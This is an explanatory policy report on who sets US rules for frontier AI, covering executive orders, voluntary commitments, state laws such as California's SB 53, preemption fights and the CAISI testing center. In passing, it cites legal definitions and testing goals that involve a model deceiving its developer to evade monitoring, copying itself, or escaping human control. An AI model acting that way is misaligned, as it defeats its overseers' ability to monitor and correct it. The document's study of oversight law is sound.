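# Who should set US rules for frontier AI: executive agreements with industry or an act of Congress

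## How a national AI rule is made and how it is undone

The US Congress has debated bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that train them) but has passed no general law. Federal policy rests on presidential orders and agreements with the companies. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary safety document. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in mid-September that lawmakers had grown more willing to regulate AI development, though the process might not be quick.

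Several states have passed their own AI laws without waiting for a national rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight laws for frontier models. The same federal-state dispute also involves Colorado's law on a related subject, automated decisions about people. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

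Who should set the rules depends partly on what each kind of rule can do. A company's promise, a president's order and an act of Congress could contain the same sentence about testing a model before release, but they would differ in whom they bind, who can punish a breach, and what a new president would have to do to undo them.

### The instruments

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Its authority must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. When President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court found that neither authorized the order and struck it down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. An order binds the officials who work for the president. It applies to a private company only where a statute already lets the president or an agency demand something of that company. A president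 can overrule or dismiss an official who ignores an order, but orders nearly always end with a clause denying outsiders any right to sue over them.

A new president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, as early as the first day in office, and doesn't have to give a reason. Some of what agencies did under the old order can outlast it. A regulation stays in force until the agency withdraws it through the required procedure, and offices, contracts and test methods may continue because nobody has told the staff to stop.

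A voluntary commitment needs no legal authority, so a White House can obtain one in weeks. It covers only the companies that sign, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. The one indirect route to a penalty is through the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, which can sue a company for deceiving consumers. A broken public promise may count as deception, but a case requires a public statement specific enough to prove false and commissioners who want to bring it. A commitment can end without anyone revoking it if a company stops honoring it or a new president stops asking companies to.

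Agencies also publish standards, which are technical documents on how to measure or manage a risk. The main publisher for AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST can publish standards under its general mission, without a new law, and companies are free to ignore them. A standard gains legal effect when, for example, a legislature writes it into a statute, a purchasing office puts it in a contract, or a court treats it as evidence of reasonable care. The next administration can rewrite or withdraw a standard with little formal process, because federal law exempts this kind of guidance from the procedure for binding rules.

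An agency can issue a binding rule only if Congress has given it power over the subject, and Congress has given no agency a general power over frontier models. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that tried to apply an old law to AI models would have a harder time defending the rule in court. Where an agency does have the power, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the steps. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from the public, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. This commonly takes a year or more. The rule binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agreed, and the agency can seek whatever penalties the underlying statute provides.

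To repeal a rule, the agency has to go through the same steps and give reasons that hold up in court. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit passive restraints, either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. After Ronald Reagan took office, the department rescinded the requirement, reasoning that most carmakers would choose automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court held that a rescission has to meet the same standard as a new rule, and that this one did not because the department had not considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts were the problem. The department issued a new passive restraint rule in 1984.

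*State Farm* allows a new administration to change policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) the Court added that an agency must show good reasons for the new policy but need not prove it better than the old one. The doctrine slows the change and requires the agency to explain it. Congress can void a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by simple majorities in both houses within a limited window, if the president signs. The next Congress can therefore void a rule that an agency finishes in the last months of a presidency. In 2017 Congress used the act to void more than a dozen rules from Barack Obama's last year in office.

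The government can also set rules as a customer, through procurement conditions, which are terms a company accepts in order to sell to federal agencies. Presidents usually base these conditions on a 1949 statute that lets them set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. Courts have limited that power, and several blocked Joe Biden's 2021 attempt to use it to require vaccination among contractors' staff. A condition binds only companies that want the business, but a company that violates it can lose the contract or be banned from future ones, and a company that falsely certifies compliance risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. A new president can change the terms for future contracts by memorandum or order, though changing the formal acquisition regulations requires more procedure. Contracts already signed keep their terms until they expire or the parties amend them.

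A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two thirds of each house pass over a veto. Most bills also need sixty votes in the Senate to end debate. Within constitutional limits, a statute can bind anyone, create an agency, set penalties, let private people sue and displace state law. It can also leave the details to an agency, but those details are then as easy to change as any other agency rule. A president who dislikes a statute has to persuade Congress to repeal it, which faces the same obstacles as passing it did. Even without repeal, the statute may weaken if officials leave posts empty or decline to bring cases, or if Congress cuts funding. Some statutes contain a sunset, a date on which the law or part of it expires unless Congress renews it.

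### When federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. Courts recognize three forms of preemption.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that federal law overrides state law, and disputes are about how much state law the wording covers. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars states from imposing slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

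Conflict preemption requires no such clause. It applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress or an agency set out to achieve. For example, the 1984 passive restraint rule deliberately gave carmakers a choice of devices. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit claiming that Honda had a duty under local law to install an airbag, because such a duty would have removed that choice.

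Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate it themselves. Nuclear plant safety is one such field, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new plants because the state's stated purpose was economic and so fell outside that field.

The second and third forms of preemption have little application to frontier models so far, because there is no general federal statute for a state law to contradict and no dense body of federal regulation that occupies the field. A federal decision to rely on voluntary measures does not normally preempt state law either. When the Coast Guard studied propeller guards for motorboats and chose not to require them, the Court held unanimously in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) that this choice did not block a state-law claim against an engine maker for leaving the guard off. Congress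 would therefore have to write an express preemption clause to displace the state frontier laws as a group.

Such a clause can set a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules on the same matter, as the meat inspection law does. The effect of a ceiling depends on how broadly that matter is defined. A ceiling on all regulation of AI models might displace a state's child safety or employment law, which a ceiling on rules about catastrophic risk might leave in place. Congress can also set a ceiling on some subjects and a floor on others, or displace state law only for a limited time. A bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, which Pillsbury described, would have temporarily preempted certain state AI laws.

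A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. It works like a ceiling, but it need not come with any federal duties. It also faces a further constitutional difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not simply order state legislatures not to legislate. A valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, by giving them rights or placing duties on them. Careful wording can often meet that test. Alternatively, Congress can offer states money on condition that they don't make or enforce such laws.

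An executive order cannot by itself override state law. The Supremacy Clause does not mention presidential instructions, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules. The exception is an order that rests on power Congress has delegated. In 1974 the Court gave an order on federal labor relations, which had a statute behind it, priority over state libel law. Without that backing, a president who objects to state laws needs others to act against them. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judged to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawsuits and threats to withhold funding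 can pressure a state, but its law stays in force until a judge blocks it, Congress displaces it or the state changes it.

### The state laws at stake

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois share a template that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set out first. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear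 weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

The central requirement is that a large developer write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it sets danger thresholds, tests against them, secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and governs its internal use of its own models. The state does not dictate the thresholds, but it can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The California lawmakers noted in their findings that major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

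California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of these laws in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm, but the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed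 to provoke that, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that class, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on December 19, 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one close to California's, but with a much shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred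 or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. Imminent danger has the same 24-hour limit as in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers. The act also creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must fund the office and disclose their owners to it, and those that fail to file face penalties of $1,000 a day. The office can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote of the legislature. Unlike California's law, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

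Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Pritzker signed its act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its new element as a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its incident-reporting deadlines and penalties match New York's. The firm regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since a company that sells a frontier model across the country is unlikely to build a separate one for three large states. That seems right for the requirements the laws share, but less so for the audits, which a company could owe to Illinois alone.

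All three states allow federal rules to replace their own in some cases. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York has a similar provision for incident reports but requires copies. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires audits as rigorous as the state's own. In California and New York, the federal standard could be a guidance document, which an agency could issue without Congress. When New York's final version became law, Davis Polk found that no such federal standard existed. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. California may thus have given federal purchasing officials the power to override parts of SB 53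 through contracts, which no executive order alone could have done.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on those who build or use "high-risk" AI systems and required annual impact assessments. Lawmakers postponed it once, then replaced it before its new start date of June 30, 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement passed eleven days after it was introduced, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no computing or revenue threshold. It covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's schooling, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or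 public benefits. Developers must document the software's uses and limits. Businesses must tell people when they use it, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The new duties apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but a pending suit by Elon Musk's company xAI, in which the Justice Department has intervened, could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

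## Biden's 2023 commitments and executive order, and what survived their revocation

President Joe Biden's administration first tried to set terms for frontier developers in the summer of 2023, before any of these state laws existed. It began with voluntary commitments and followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Enough time has now passed to see which parts of the policy ended with the order.

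### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. The administration presented them as a first step. It was already drafting an executive order and planned to seek bipartisan legislation, according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from the AGORA database of AI policy documents. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

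The most demanding promise was to red-team every major new model, which means having testers attack it to find out what harm it can do. Companies said they would use outside experts as well as their own staff. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, or copy itself. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies would also share information about dangers with one another and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models against theft and insider threats, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model's safety evaluations and limitations. The last two commitments, to study AI's risks to society and to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change, are so general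 that a company could hardly break them.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already released, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the benchmarks. A company behind the frontier therefore owed very little when it brought out a new model. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

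The 2023 commitments gave nobody the job of checking whether the companies complied. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS the day they were announced, noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The only legal risk was a Federal Trade Commission case for deception, and a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" would be hard to prove false. The commitments had no effect on state law.

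The commitments also had no end date. The companies said they intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That condition doesn't depend on who is president, so Trump had no document to revoke, and Wang and colleagues observe that the commitments outlived Biden's order. But the condition doesn't specify federal regulations, so a company that wanted to drop its promises on public reporting or the security of model weights might now argue that California's SB 53 has replaced them.

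### Whether the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues also made the most thorough attempt to check compliance. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. They accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

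The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its existing business better.

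The scores alone don't show that voluntary commitments work. They don't account for what companies were doing before they signed, so a high score may describe a company that would have done the same things anyway.

Scores also varied widely by subject. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies support the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The average among the eight that made them was 84 percent.

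A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. An earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, which Wang and colleagues summarize, relied on the companies' own answers to questions and found a similar pattern, with visible work on red-teaming and watermarking and much less on sharing information or rewarding outside reports.

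The study's evidence ends three weeks before Biden left office, so it can't show whether companies became less careful about keeping their commitments after he left. A later case shows how hard that would be to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling that first release experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. The 2023 text requires a report for significant public releases but sets no deadline, so the delay was not a clear breach.

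### The executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from private companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broad, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

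Nobody can apply that definition with confidence before a model exists, and often not for some time afterward. The order therefore set a numerical test for Commerce to use until it wrote its own. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a training run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

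Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests. They did not need permission for anything, and the reporting duty gave officials no power to delay a release, however bad the test results were. It also did not change state law.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for directing industry toward national defense. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the country's industrial base. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. This made the duty much stronger than the July commitments, at least on paper.

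The Commerce Department set out its legal case in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and intelligence equipment already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies are building the most capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure. It added that the government must also prepare for adversaries who use such models. Some Republican lawmakers and industry groups objected that the Defense Production Act did not cover supervising commercial software. The department's case for collecting information is fairly strong, since the act expressly allows industry surveys, but the case for licensing models under the act would have been much weaker. No court ruled on the question before the executive order ended.

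The order also gave NIST a large amount of technical work. The agency had 270 days to write a companion for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide to finding and handling risks), another on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. It also had to begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST published the two companions in July 2024, along with a draft guide to managing the risk that people misuse powerful models.

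### January 2025

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so its revocation was expected. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is the 59th item in a list of 78 presidential actions. The reasons Trump gave concerned diversity programs, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, and AI appears in the document only in the title of Biden's order.

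Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required nothing of companies. Trump told advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies were to grant every available exemption until those changes were final. The order also called for an action plan within 180 days and for revisions within 60 days to two White House budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The budget office replaced both memos in April 2025 but kept parts of them, including a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

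This review mattered little for the reporting duty, because Commerce had never issued a final rule on it. The department met the 90-day deadline by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it believed were developing such models. It proposed a permanent system on September 11, 2024. Developers above the threshold would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that nothing had changed. Public comments closed on October 11, about three months before the inauguration.

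The department's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The listing did not commit the department to act, and a proposed rule is not legally binding.

A final rule would probably not have survived for long, because the new Congress could have voided it under the Congressional Review Act. If Congress had left it alone, officials might still have declined to enforce it, as they did with another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued that rule in January 2025 to set worldwide export controls on advanced chips and some model weights. In May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Administrative Procedure Act could not make officials enforce the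 rule, but it kept the text in the Code of Federal Regulations. About a year later, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the department had still not formally removed it.

Revoking Biden's order did not remove the legal powers behind it. A later president could issue the same survey under the Defense Production Act if Congress keeps the act in force, since most of it expires unless renewed. Biden had also ordered Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That plan relied on emergency powers and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that this emergency "remains in effect".

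The 10²⁶ threshold also survived the order's revocation, in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers are therefore again legally required to report part of what Biden had demanded under a defense statute, although they report to state officials and the required contents differ. California, for example, doesn't require developers to give notice of a planned training run.

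### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The institute was part of NIST and would do much of the new testing work. It was easy to close because no statute had created it, but revoking the order did not close it automatically because the department had set it up under its own authority.

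In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The July 2023 commitments had mentioned sharing information with governments without explaining how, and these agreements set out a way to do it for two of the sixteen signatories. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release and published the results late that year, but the institute could not block either release.

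On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Lutnick as complaining that "censorship and regulations" had spread "under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute's standards were voluntary and had limited no one.

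The center's stated work changed less. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Biden's order had also called for developers' test results on biological weapons and hacking, as well as on whether a model could replicate itself. Lutnick's list omits self-replication, though the words "such as" allow for other risks. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

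Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties and from industry. The center would stay inside NIST and be companies' main government contact for testing. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard Kennedy School, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

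The center's dealings with developers favor the first reading. Under Trump's July 2025 action plan, CAISI was to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of security work with CAISI. OpenAI said it had fixed flaws that the center's testers found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Anthropic said it had given government testers access to its safeguards so they could look for ways around them. The relationships that began with the 2024 agreements had continued after the president and secretary changed and the center was renamed.

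Carvao has the stronger argument about purpose, since Lutnick openly changed the priorities and no law prevented him. A testing office can keep its staff and contacts while its leaders decide that some risks no longer need testing, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

The compulsory part of Biden's policy disappeared while a voluntary part continued, probably because both sides still wanted the testing. Legal form does not explain the difference, because a secretary could have ended the testing agreements even more easily than Trump ended Biden's order. The companies got expert scrutiny from people with access to classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and the administration learned what the models could do. Mandatory reports had no comparable support from the administration, which had campaigned against them. If shared interest is the explanation, CAISI survived because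 two presidents and a few companies found it useful, and its survival is little evidence of what would happen if one of them no longer did. Trump's June 2026 order later gave the center a part in testing models before release, and bills in Congress would codify it.

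## The failed moratorium on state AI laws and the order that followed

By the spring of 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order without replacing it with binding duties, so any new rules for AI developers were likely to come from the states. Republican leaders in Congress tried twice that year to block state AI laws by statute. After both attempts failed, Trump pursued the same aim by executive order.

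### The moratorium in Congress

The first attempt at a moratorium was a short clause in a long tax and spending bill. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed barring states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States would still have been able to enforce criminal laws, general laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no.

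The clause would have exempted companies from state rules without setting any federal ones. A ban enacted that summer would have lasted until the summer of 2035, past the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections, unless Congress repealed it.

The sponsors had chosen a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the sixty votes that most bills need. Such a bill has to satisfy the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one. If the objection is valid, it takes sixty votes to keep the provision. A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so in June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created the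 program in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet.

Democrats warned that Cruz's early wording could endanger a state's share of the whole program. The final drafts were narrower. The bill would have added $500 million to the program, and only states that accepted some of the new money would have risked their broadband funds by regulating AI, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the legal research group LawAI. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, allowed that version.

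The rewrite had turned a national ban into a condition that states could refuse by giving up broadband money. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, pointed out during the Senate fight that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the money, while California and New York could do without it and keep enforcing their laws. The moratorium would therefore have had the least effect in the states most likely to regulate developers.

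Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators objected, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Seventeen Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop the clause. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law with misgivings, supported the moratorium, but the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

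On June 29 Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The pause would last five years, and states could keep laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child safety groups argued that companies would use those words to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 before dawn on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

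That tally understates support for preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, since its supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded defeat after the compromise collapsed. Still, the vote shows that supporters could not win even a simple majority for this version in a chamber their party controlled.

House leaders tried again in November, this time with the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard into that bill or pass one separately. The Byrd rule does not apply to a defense bill, so a preemption clause would not have had to be tied to money, but the bill would have needed sixty votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that Republicans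 would look for another. Congress passed the defense bill without it.

### What the order told officials to do

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025, while the defense bill was still going through Congress. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" that burden start-ups in particular, state laws that force ideological bias into models, and states that regulate beyond their borders. The only example he named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results".

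The order only instructs federal officials to sue states, list objectionable laws, restrict grants, explore federal rules that might displace state ones, and draft a bill. It doesn't itself preempt any state law, and Trump didn't claim that it could. He wrote that his administration had to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" and would act against the most onerous state laws in the meantime.

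According to Bullock, a draft of the order that leaked in November also attacked California's SB 53 and mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The signed version contains neither passage. Bullock took the deletion as a sign that officials had become somewhat less likely to target the frontier safety laws, though he still thought they probably would.

Much of the plan depended on the commerce secretary, who had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. S&P Global Market Intelligence described the coming list as a road map for the Justice Department's lawsuits. The ban on broadband money applied only to states with laws on the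 list, and the Federal Communications Commission had 90 days from the list's publication to begin its own task.

At the end of April, seven weeks after the deadline, the department had still not published a list, according to a summary of the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). No company or industry group could go to court to demand the list, because the order has the usual clause denying outsiders any right to sue.

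### The suit against Colorado

The Justice Department met its 30-day deadline with a day to spare. On January 9, 2026, the attorney general created an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The task force drew its members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's leadership. The Department of Justice's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeated the legal grounds in Trump's order and did not name a state law to challenge.

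On April 9 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The company argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

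The Department of Justice based its claim on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection rather than on interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations, the two theories that the order spelled out. In its press release, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall more heavily on one race or sex. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division, said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias".

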